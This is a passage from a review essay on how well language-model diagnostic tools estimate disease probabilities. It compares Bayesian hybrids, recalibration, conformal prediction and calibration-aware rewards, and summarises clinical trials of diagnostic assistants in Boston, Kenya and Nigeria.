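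The other common cause is the independence assumption. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) applies a separate correction to its probabilities because naive Bayes, the kind of model that makes this assumption, can be overconfident when findings are related. Suppose MoBayes asks the headache patient whether the pain began suddenly and then whether it peaked within a minute. If the two answers always agree, the second adds no information. A program that treats them as independent would apply the ratio of 1/9 twice if she answered no to both, lowering the probability of a bleed to 0.3%. The correct probability is still 2.7%, at which she still needs the scan.

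Errors like this may not show up in an accuracy test, because migraine ranks first with or without them. *A Bayesian Network Classifier* (Cooper, 2013) gives this as part of the reason naive Bayes models do well in such tests.

MoBayes can produce extreme probabilities. In one consultation that Kesmen and colleagues print, a simulated patient has chest pain, smokes and has previously had a collapsed lung. After 15 questions, including one about the colour of a rash and one about whether the pain is "heartbreaking", MoBayes assigns a probability of 99.9% to a collapsed lung, which is the correct diagnosis.

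Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe a similar case, a 79-year-old woman who also has a collapsed lung. The commercial program assigned only 6% to a collapsed lung and a combined 62% to angina and a possible heart attack. Its scores may not be calibrated either, and the two patients are not identical. But a doctor who commented on her case wanted more questions about the heart, and someone who trusted a figure of 99.9% might see no reason to ask them.

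### Difficult patients and wrong answers

Kesmen and colleagues also tested patients who were overanxious, distrustful, dazed or verbose. MoBayes's score stayed high while the standalone model's fell, and they describe the standalone model as collapsing. (The main text identifies that model as GPT-5.4 and the appendix as GPT-5.4-nano.) Counting the wrong diagnoses gives a more mixed result:

| Simulated patient | Score, MoBayes | Score, standalone | Wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, MoBayes | Wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, standalone |
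|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 88 | 70 | 18 | 28 |
| Overanxious | 87 | 53 | 20 | 8 |
| Distrustful | 92 | 51 | 12 | 4 |
| Dazed | 82 | 49 | 28 | 24 |
| Verbose | 84 | 60 | 28 | 28 |

The standalone model's score fell mainly because it abstained more often. With distrustful patients, it gave a diagnosis in only 36% of cases but was right in 89% of those. MoBayes gave a diagnosis in 96% of cases and was right in 88% of those, which is impressive if the aim is to diagnose as many patients as possible. With dazed patients, MoBayes still gave a diagnosis in 96% of cases, but 29% of those diagnoses were wrong. A higher τ would have made it abstain more often. Being able to adjust τ is an advantage over a standalone model, whose tendency to abstain depends on its prompt.

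The separate module makes errors easier to trace. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses from the six versions on DDXPlus. In 19% of them, the table could not clearly separate the diseases even with every finding supplied. In 49%, the program had recorded several symptoms the patient did not have. Some of these symptoms came from the simulator, which occasionally made them up, and others came from the language model that coded the replies. For most of the remaining errors, the researchers found no fault in the table or the recorded answers.

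The language model therefore remains a major source of error even when it has no part in the reasoning. Versions with weaker language models tended to record more false symptoms. A reviewer can at least see which recorded answer was wrong and recalculate without it, which is much harder with a language model used alone. Companies already use this transparency as a selling point, although a decision can be explainable and still wrong. Infermedica's *Launching Conversational Triage* advertises a product that combines a language model with Bayesian inference and describes its reasoning as "explainable, deterministic, and fully transparent".

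### Stopping without counting the cost

The most serious weakness for patient safety is the stopping rule, which depends only on the probability of the leading disease. With τ at 95%, the rule could allow a diagnosis of migraine, at 97.3%, for the headache patient who denied a sudden onset, even though her risk of a bleed is high enough to warrant a scan.

Raising τ to 98% would solve the problem for this patient but create others. Another patient might have a 60% probability of migraine, 39.5% of tension headache and 0.5% of a bleed. MoBayes would abstain, although neither of the likely diagnoses is an emergency and the probability of a bleed is well below the threshold for a scan. A single threshold for the leading disease doesn't account for whether the remaining uncertainty matters to the decision.

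A better rule would choose between actions instead of diagnoses. For each action a, the program would calculate the expected cost

Σ b(d) × C(a, d)

where C(a, d) is the harm of taking that action when the patient has disease d. It would then select the action with the lowest total. For the headache patient, measured in unneeded scans:

| Action | Harm if bleed | Harm if migraine | Expected cost at 2.7% |
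|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Send home | 49 | 0 | 1.32 |

The program would recommend the scan. For the patient with a 0.5% probability of a bleed, the expected loss is 0.25 if she is sent home and 0.995 if she is scanned, so the program would recommend sending her home without first distinguishing migraine from tension headache.

The same costs give a better way to choose questions. Asking about the onset gains 0.36 bits of information but on its own cannot change the decision to scan. If the patient has denied a sudden onset, the program can ask whether bright light hurts her eyes, which is true of 80% of migraine patients and 30% of bleed patients. Her answer gains only 0.022 bits but can change the decision, because a yes lowers the probability of a bleed to 1.0% and a no raises it to 8.9%.

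Among the 740 patients who deny a sudden onset, 582 would say yes and go home, including 6 with a bleed. The other 158 would have a scan, which 144 of them would not need. If each missed bleed counts as 49 unneeded scans, the total harm is 6 × 49 + 144 = 438, compared with 720 if everyone had a scan. With τ at 95%, MoBayes could stop before asking this question, because migraine is already above the threshold.

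Some systems take severity into account. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent called CASANDE on coded patients. During the interview, the agent earns a reward for correctly ruling out more severe diseases, even if they are less likely than others. At the end, it earns another for keeping the severe diseases that belong on its list of possible diagnoses. It can also choose to stop the interview, and it learns the value of stopping from the quality of its current list.

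CASANDE's rewards treat all severe diseases alike, so they are cruder than a full table of losses. DDXPlus includes a severity level for each disease, which would be enough for a first version of such a table in MoBayes. Clinicians would have to supply the loss values, and they would probably disagree about them, as they did about the threshold for ovarian surgery.

An expected-cost rule also needs small probabilities to be accurate. If the program counted the headache patient's denial twice and put her risk at 0.3%, the calculated expected cost of sending her home would be only 0.15 unneeded scans, and the rule would wrongly favor that choice.

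## Can training or added checks calibrate the model instead?

Instead of using a separate Bayesian module to get the small probabilities that an expected-cost rule needs, developers can correct a language model's estimates, filter out the doubtful ones, or train the model to give better ones. Several of these methods work well on cases like those the developers had data for, but most need fresh data for other patients. Some never produce a probability of disease.

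### Recalibrating on local patients

The simplest method is recalibration. A hospital collects the model's probabilities for patients whose diagnoses it later confirmed, then fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed ones. A common version, logistic recalibration, has two parameters:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The parameter a shifts every estimate up or down, which corrects a wrong starting rate. The parameter b stretches the estimates or pulls them together, which corrects underconfidence or overconfidence.

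Suppose a model learned from case reports in which half of severe headaches are bleeds, and it also counts the answer about sudden onset twice. It gives odds of 81 to 1 after a yes and 1 to 81 after a no. A clinic compares these estimates with the outcomes of the 1,000 invented headache patients:

| Sudden onset? | Model's probability of a bleed | Bleeds observed | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
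| Yes | 98.8% | 180 of 260 | 69.2% |
| No | 1.2% | 20 of 740 | 2.7% |

The fitted values are a = −1.39 and b = 0.5. Halving the log odds undoes the double counting, and subtracting 1.39 divides the odds by four, which replaces the even odds of the case reports with the clinic's 1 to 4. The 740 patients who denied a sudden onset move from below the 2% threshold to above it, so they get scans. The curve fits perfectly only because it has two parameters and the example has two groups. In practice, estimates spread over the whole range, and the curve is least certain at the low end, where few patients have the disease.

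The best medical evidence for recalibration comes from Lee and colleagues, whose correction removed most of MedJev's large error on hospital deaths. But recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot fix a score that ranks them at random. It also needs enough cases. A clinic with only 74 patients who denied a sudden onset would see two bleeds among them on average, but 13% of the time it would see none and might conclude that the risk was zero. A correction can also be wrong where bleeds are rarer. In a general practice where 5% of these headaches are bleeds, the same corrected model would still give patients who denied a sudden onset a risk of 2.7%, although their true risk is 0.6%.

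### Sending doubtful cases to a clinician

Another approach uses confidence only to decide which cases need review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) compares two measures of confidence, agreement across five runs and token probability. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, conducted interactive consultations on 551 cases of seven common acute conditions and got 84% right. When software accepted the half of the cases with the strongest agreement, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right, or about three errors in 275. Accepting the half with the highest token probability gave 89.8%, or about 28 errors. To keep accuracy at or above 98%, the software could accept 61% of cases by agreement and none by token probability.

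Agreement between runs can be lower on urgent cases. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that triages readings from patients monitored at home. The agent put 83 of 100 readings in the same category in all five runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between runs was 0.92 for readings that needed no action but 0.62 for urgent ones. This failure is fairly safe because disagreement sends the urgent readings to a clinician.

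The dangerous case is a patient on whom the runs agree. If a model correctly gives the headache patient a 2.7% probability of a bleed, and each run prints a diagnosis at random in proportion to its probability, all five runs will print "migraine" 87% of the time. She would then pass the filter and go home without a scan. Agreement measures how likely the leading diagnosis is, but the decision to scan her depends on how likely a bleed is.

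The cut-off for a filter also has to suit the model. In the exam experiment by Bentegeac and colleagues, the token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B and almost 100% for GPT-4o. Token probability can also become less reliable at ranking right answers above wrong ones on new material. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 73% on US questions to 59% on questions from mainland China.

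Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States, already uses a confidence filter. Software from K Health questions patients by structured chat, then shows the physician a diagnosis and treatment plan only when its confidence is high enough, which is about 80% of the time according to Medical Economics (2025). Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) compared the software's initial recommendations with the physicians' final ones. Reviewers of 461 visits rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%, as reported by JUCM, an urgent care journal. These ratings are good evidence for the advice that passed the filter, but they don't test the filter itself, because reviewers had no recommendation to rate when the software withheld one.

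### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The usual version has three steps:

1. Take n past patients with confirmed diagnoses. Give each a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
2. Choose a target, such as 95%. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
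3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The list then contains the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time, on average, as long as the new patient and the past ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population. The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the model is, although a worse model produces longer lists. In 2023, Bhawesh Kumar and colleagues applied the method to multiple-choice questions, including medical ones, and found that a language model was less accurate on questions with longer lists, so a long list can serve as a warning that the model's answer is less reliable.

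The guarantee covers less than a clinician might think, because it applies to patients overall and not to each diagnosis. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 headache patients the correct probabilities. The scores are 2.7% for 720 patients, 30.8% for 180, 69.2% for 80, and 97.3% for the 20 with a bleed but no sudden onset. With a 95% target, the cut-off is the 951st lowest score, 69.2%. Patients who report a sudden onset get a list with both diagnoses, and patients who deny it get a list with migraine alone. The lists include the correct diagnosis for 980 of the 1,000 patients, which is better than the target, but the 20 patients whose diagnosis is missing all have bleeds.

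Raising the target to 99% puts both diagnoses on every list, which makes the lists uninformative. A better remedy is to calibrate separately for each disease, so that the guarantee covers 95% of bleeds as well as 95% of migraines. In this example, that would put a bleed on every patient's list, which is appropriate because every patient should have a scan at a 2% threshold. But the method then needs confirmed cases of every disease. A disease must stay on every list until the hospital has at least 19 confirmed cases of it for a 95% guarantee, or 99 for a 99% guarantee. Collecting that many cases of a rare must-not-miss diagnosis could take years.

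The guarantee also stops applying when the population changes. If half of the bleed patients at another clinic, rather than a tenth, denied a sudden onset, the lists from the original 95% cut-off would be right only 90% of the time, and the clinic would see no sign of this in the output.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The usual rewards in reinforcement learning tend to make models overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and earns

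reward = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out at

p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its actual probability of being correct. The value is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

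The log score would not work here, even though it is also strictly proper. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With a log penalty, giving that answer with 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. Writing nonsense with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model would learn to write nonsense. With the Brier penalty, the best answer earns 0.25 on average, while nonsense still earns zero. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the problem by training a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model can't switch to a worse answer.

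Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages. They had removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when information was missing. The table compares accuracy and ECE on these questions and the average ECE on six other sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) | ECE on other question sets (points) |
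|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the overconfidence after post-training therefore comes from the rewards developers choose, which they can change. On unfamiliar questions, the 21-point error is an improvement but still far too large for a clinical threshold. None of the six sets used patient records.

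The reward also barely penalizes a model for ignoring a small risk of a dangerous disease. For the headache patient who denied a sudden onset, answering "migraine" with an accurate confidence of 97.3% earns 0.9467 on average, while answering with 100% confidence, which ignores her risk of a bleed, earns 0.9459. A developer could instead reward an accurate probability for each dangerous disease and give more weight to errors near the decision threshold.

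### Teaching a model to update

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' theorem. In the main task, an assistant recommends flights to a user over several rounds and has to infer the user's preferences from their choices, such as whether price matters more than the number of stops. Before this training, the models improved little after the first round, whereas the Bayesian program kept improving. Fine-tuning the models on the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, worked better than fine-tuning them on the options the user actually preferred, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

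Imitating a teacher program that makes mistakes works better than learning the right answers. The program's early recommendations are reasonable guesses given little evidence, so the model can learn from them how far the evidence supports a conclusion. The right answers include information that nobody could have had at that point. Similarly, a patient's recorded diagnosis often depends on a scan that came later.

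This result weakens the claim that a language model cannot learn to revise its beliefs. Such training is also a better remedy than instructing a model to reason as a Bayesian, which did not make probabilities more accurate on average in the experiments by Yamin and colleagues. However, a medical version of the teacher would need a table of priors and likelihoods, just as MoBayes does, and a model that imitated the teacher faithfully would reproduce any errors in the table. The trained model might improve on MoBayes by handling findings outside the table, which MoBayes cannot use, but the results on flight preferences provide no evidence on whether it would handle them sensibly.

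### Keeping the model in the loop

Some hybrids get probabilities from the language model and use a program to do the arithmetic. BED-LLM (Deepro Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) has the model propose hypotheses and questions, then uses the model's predicted answers to estimate each question's expected information gain. In games of Twenty Questions and tests of inferring a user's preferences, it did much better than simply prompting the model to ask questions. MedClarify (2026) applies a similar idea to follow-up questions in diagnosis.

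BIRD, by Yu Feng and colleagues (2024), restructures the estimate further by dividing it between a language model and a program. The language model lists the factors that bear on a decision and gives rough probabilities for combinations of them. The program then fits a Bayesian model to those figures. For a new case, the language model only has to judge which factors the text supports, and the program calculates the probability. These probabilities matched human judgements better than those that language models stated directly, but the tests used everyday decisions, not clinical ones.

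These systems need no table prepared in advance, so they can include a disease or symptom that MoBayes does not cover. But every number comes from the model. If the model gives a bleed a 2.7% probability and a program samples 20 diagnoses from it, there is a 58% chance that none of them will be a bleed. The program will then assign no value to any question that could reveal one. Developers can avoid this by adding the must-not-miss diagnoses to the list themselves.

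### Calling a risk calculator

For some decisions, researchers have already built and validated a formula, and the model only has to call it. Ferreira Santos and colleagues showed how much this can help by putting the values that models had extracted into the correct cardiovascular formula. Choosing the right calculator is still difficult. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,009 multiple-choice questions covering 35 calculators. On a subset of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 66.0% right, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and o1 is now an old model. About half of the best models' errors came from misunderstanding the question or case, and only 7% came from not knowing the calculators.

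A calculator also needs the right findings. The Ottawa rule for subarachnoid haemorrhage, which Jeffrey Perry and colleagues published in 2013, lists six features, any one of which means the patient should be investigated. It applies only to alert patients whose headache peaked within an hour. A system that never asked about the onset would not have the information to determine whether the rule applied, so connecting it to a calculator would not fix an incomplete interview. The rule also gives a yes or no rather than a probability, and many symptoms have no validated calculator.

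### Buying tests on a budget

Without added checks, language models tend to order too many tests and referrals. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), is designed to control this by having one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and the others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, veto expensive tests of little value, and check the panel's work. In one version, the panel sees the estimated cost of its tests and can cancel them. The panel names a diagnosis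 once its certainty passes a threshold.

The prompt tells the first doctor to update the probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but no program does the calculation. MAI-DxO is therefore a standalone model with a more elaborate prompt, and Kesmen and colleagues' objections fully apply to it.

It nevertheless did very well on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a second model revealed findings only on request. The physicians, all generalists, worked on 56 of the cases without reference materials:

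| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's main benefit with o3 was lower cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel generated a question about whether he had swallowed any sanitiser and ordered a blood test that confirmed it, for a total of $795.

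Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use references. On more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

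These results seriously challenge the view that accurate diagnosis requires a separate Bayesian module, but they are weaker evidence about safe decisions. Nori and colleagues scored the system on accuracy and cost, not on whether its stated probabilities were right, and their complex cases included no healthy patients, so they could not measure false alarms. The budget includes the price of a test but not the harm of a missed disease. Among patients with the headache patient's 2.7% risk of a bleed, 36 of 37 scans would find nothing, so a panel member whose job is to veto expensive, low-yield tests might well cancel hers.

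### What carries over to other patients

The methods differ in what they give a clinician and in what a hospital must redo when its patients differ from those in the original data:

| Method | Output | When the patients change |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A probability of disease | Refit with local outcomes |
| Agreement or confidence filter | A ranking of cases by reliability | Reset the cut-off and recheck the ranking |
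| Conformal prediction | A set of diagnoses | Recalculate the cut-off, or the guarantee lapses |
| Calibration rewards | A probability that the answer is right | Check and recalibrate |
| Bayesian teaching | Choices that follow the evidence better | Check the starting rates; the updating may carry over |
| In-loop hybrids | A probability, or the next question | Supply local rates and check the model's figures |
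| Risk calculator | Usually a probability of disease | Validate locally, and refit if needed |
| MAI-DxO | A diagnosis and a series of tests | Test on local patients, including healthy ones |

None of these methods keeps its probabilities accurate in every population. Neither does a Bayesian module, because its table also describes particular patients, and the networks that Saley and colleagues built also needed a large correction. A hospital whose language model ranks patients well could therefore get usable probabilities for common conditions by recalibrating the model on the hospital's own records, without replacing the model's reasoning. For a disease that the hospital confirms three times a year, it would have too few outcomes to check either the language model or a Bayesian module, and would need to pool data with other hospitals.

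## Does poor calibration harm patients or mislead clinicians?

Poor calibration can harm patients when software or staff following a written protocol act directly on a model's probability. When the model only advises a clinician, the evidence of harm is much weaker. Trials of these advisory models have found small improvements in diagnosis and no clear effect on patients' recovery. Some of the advice was dangerous, but most of the researchers did not measure whether miscalibration caused it.

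### When a wrong probability changes a decision

Net benefit shows when a miscalibrated probability matters. It counts a model's true positives and subtracts its false positives, with a weight that depends on the risk threshold for acting. Because clinicians disagree about that threshold, researchers usually use decision-curve analysis, which calculates net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the model with acting on every patient or on none.

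The overconfident model in the recalibration example gave headache patients with sudden onset a 98.8% probability of a bleed instead of 69.2%, and those without sudden onset 1.2% instead of 2.7%. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients, in units of one bleed found. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold for acting | Correct probabilities | Overconfident model | Acting on everyone |
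|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 184 | 178 | 184 |
| 10% | 171 | 171 | 111 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | −600 |
| 80% | 0 | −140 | −3,000 |

The model's error changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the correct one, here between 1.2% and 2.7% or between 69.2% and 98.8%. At a 2% threshold, the model misses 20 bleeds. At 80%, which might suit a dangerous operation, 260 patients go to surgery, 80 of whom have only a migraine. At 10% or 50%, the error does no harm. The model's expected calibration error is 8.8 points at every threshold, so a hospital cannot judge from that figure alone whether the model is safe to use.

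If a model gets every patient's odds wrong by the same factor, using it has the same effect as choosing the wrong threshold. MedJev overestimated the odds of death in hospital by a factor of about 17. If that factor were the same for every patient, a hospital that meant to act at a 10% risk would be acting at a true risk of about 0.65%. Its staff would spend time on many patients who did not need extra care. When a model underestimates risk, patients who need extra care go without it.

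Errors that differ between groups of patients are harder to correct. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions that researchers put to 16 language models. The models had to predict a patient's risk of death in fifty of the questions and the cost of care in another fifty. The researchers changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity between versions of a case, but the models' predictions often changed. The average score for consistency across race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5.

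This is a reason for concern about using language models as risk estimators, but it does not test calibration. If men and women with the same record die at different rates, a calibrated model should give them different probabilities. The researchers would have needed to compare the models' probabilities with what happened to real patients to find out whether the differences were errors.

### Assistants on real cases

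An assistant that only suggests diagnoses needs a good ranking more than exact percentages, and models now rank diagnoses very well. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in *Science* in which Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave real emergency department cases to OpenAI's o1 and to attending physicians. The model did better at every stage of care tested. However, it was not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. It also worked from notes that clinicians had already written, so the study did not test how well it could get the facts from a patient.

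*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does question patients. Google's AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviewed 100 adults by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. It then showed them possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk.

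No physician had to stop a chat. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and placed it in the top three in 75%. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its management plans about as highly as the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

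These results provide little evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints, those with more than one main complaint, and those who could not use a computer in English. Even among the patients they accepted, 100 chats are too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of AMIE's chats were bad enough to stop, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100.

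AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of candidate diagnoses and a list of missing information, which it uses to choose its next question. This partly answers the complaint that language models lack a persistent belief state, although its list of diagnoses is text rather than a calculated posterior. The researchers did not report whether AMIE could give a probability for each diagnosis, and the clinicians did not need those probabilities.

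### How much assistants help

Most trials compare clinicians who have an assistant with clinicians who do not. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a first meta-analysis by Feuerriegel and colleagues, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a small improvement (Hedges' g = 0.20). Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), an update with 42 studies puts the effect at 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means that the average physician with an assistant does better than about 59% of physicians without one.

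The estimate barely changed when the number of studies nearly tripled, even though models improved substantially over the same period. This suggests that the main limit is how physicians use the advice rather than its quality. But most studies took place in simulated settings, and the benefit varied between specialties and models, so the average may not apply to a particular clinic.

A recent randomized trial found no benefit to accuracy. The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, which RheumNow describes as a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first on their own and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual search tools:

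| | Right before using the tool | Right after | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Usual search tools | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed on its own also got 33.3% right, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. Physicians who copied its answers would get the same result, but the matching figures do not prove that they did. The researchers reported over-reliance on the tool and persistent overconfidence, but confidence was about the same in both groups, so Prof. Valmed does not seem to have caused the overconfidence. A tool with 33.3% accuracy cannot help much however well it states its uncertainty, and for these cases a lack of knowledge is probably a larger problem than poor calibration.

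In another rheumatology trial, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found that medical students were more accurate with a language model than with conventional resources or than the model alone. The students were also more confident, with an average rating of 7.0 against 6.1, but this is not an error when accuracy has risen too. They spent much longer on each case, 505 seconds on average against 287, so they may have used the model to think the case through, whereas the physicians in the ALLIANCE trial used it to save time.

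### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Evidence from routine care comes mainly from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe independently. The network added AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, to its electronic records.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinician had asked the tool for advice. The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, or 7.8%. The final notes reflected that advice fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, so clinicians appeared to adopt at least part of it 58% of the time. When a clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the tool's advice led to a full or partial correction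 only 22% of the time.

The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. At least some of this gap has a simpler explanation than automation bias. When the researchers audited the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored the tool would leave that treatment in place, and the reviewers would count the advice as adopted. To benefit from good advice, clinicians had to change something, and in 62% of all visits they changed nothing.

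The tool helped to remove a risk in 118 visits, more than the 67 in which harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

Better calibration would not have prevented most of the errors. The most common error, in 54 of the 115 visits, was recommending an unsuitable drug. The tool had no access to Kenyan guidelines and sometimes recommended medicines or tests that the clinics did not have. It also misread local abbreviations, such as reading "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Poor calibration could have contributed to the errors in the 37 visits where the tool left out an important possible diagnosis, because a model that gives a dangerous disease too low a probability may not mention it. But the tool did not state probabilities, so the review cannot show whether this happened.

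### What happened to the patients

A later version of AI Consult checked the clinician's notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI, linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. However, the study measured the quality of care, which does not fully determine whether a patient recovers.

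*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) therefore followed the patients themselves in a randomized trial. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and dying.

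Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool is unlikely to have greatly reduced or increased treatment failures.

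The trial cannot rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers also excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral on arrival. Those patients are the most likely to have a must-not-miss diagnosis, although clinicians may have recognised the danger without a tool.

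An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of their decisions to be unjustified. Given these counts, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved good advice that clinicians followed only in part or ignored.

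The clinicians therefore had the opposite problem from automation bias. The review also covered only red alerts, so it does not show how often the tool gave a dangerously ill patient a green signal, which would have reassured a clinician who trusted the tool.

### Better notes without better decisions

Reviewers rated a sample of clinical notes from both groups of the Kenyan trial, and the notes written with the tool were clearly better. For example, the odds of a more appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. Yet the patients did not clearly recover better. One possible explanation comes from a Nigerian experiment, in which researchers compared the notes with judgements by doctors who had examined the same patients.

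*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in two clinics in Kano. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. An on-site physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection or anaemia.

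The feedback led health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. The on-site physicians saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the on-site physicians' own plans. Health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative, and they did not find significantly more disease.

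The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. This is strong evidence against relying on a moderately trained health worker to filter out bad advice. It may not apply to senior doctors, who know more, or to these health workers' usual work, since they said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

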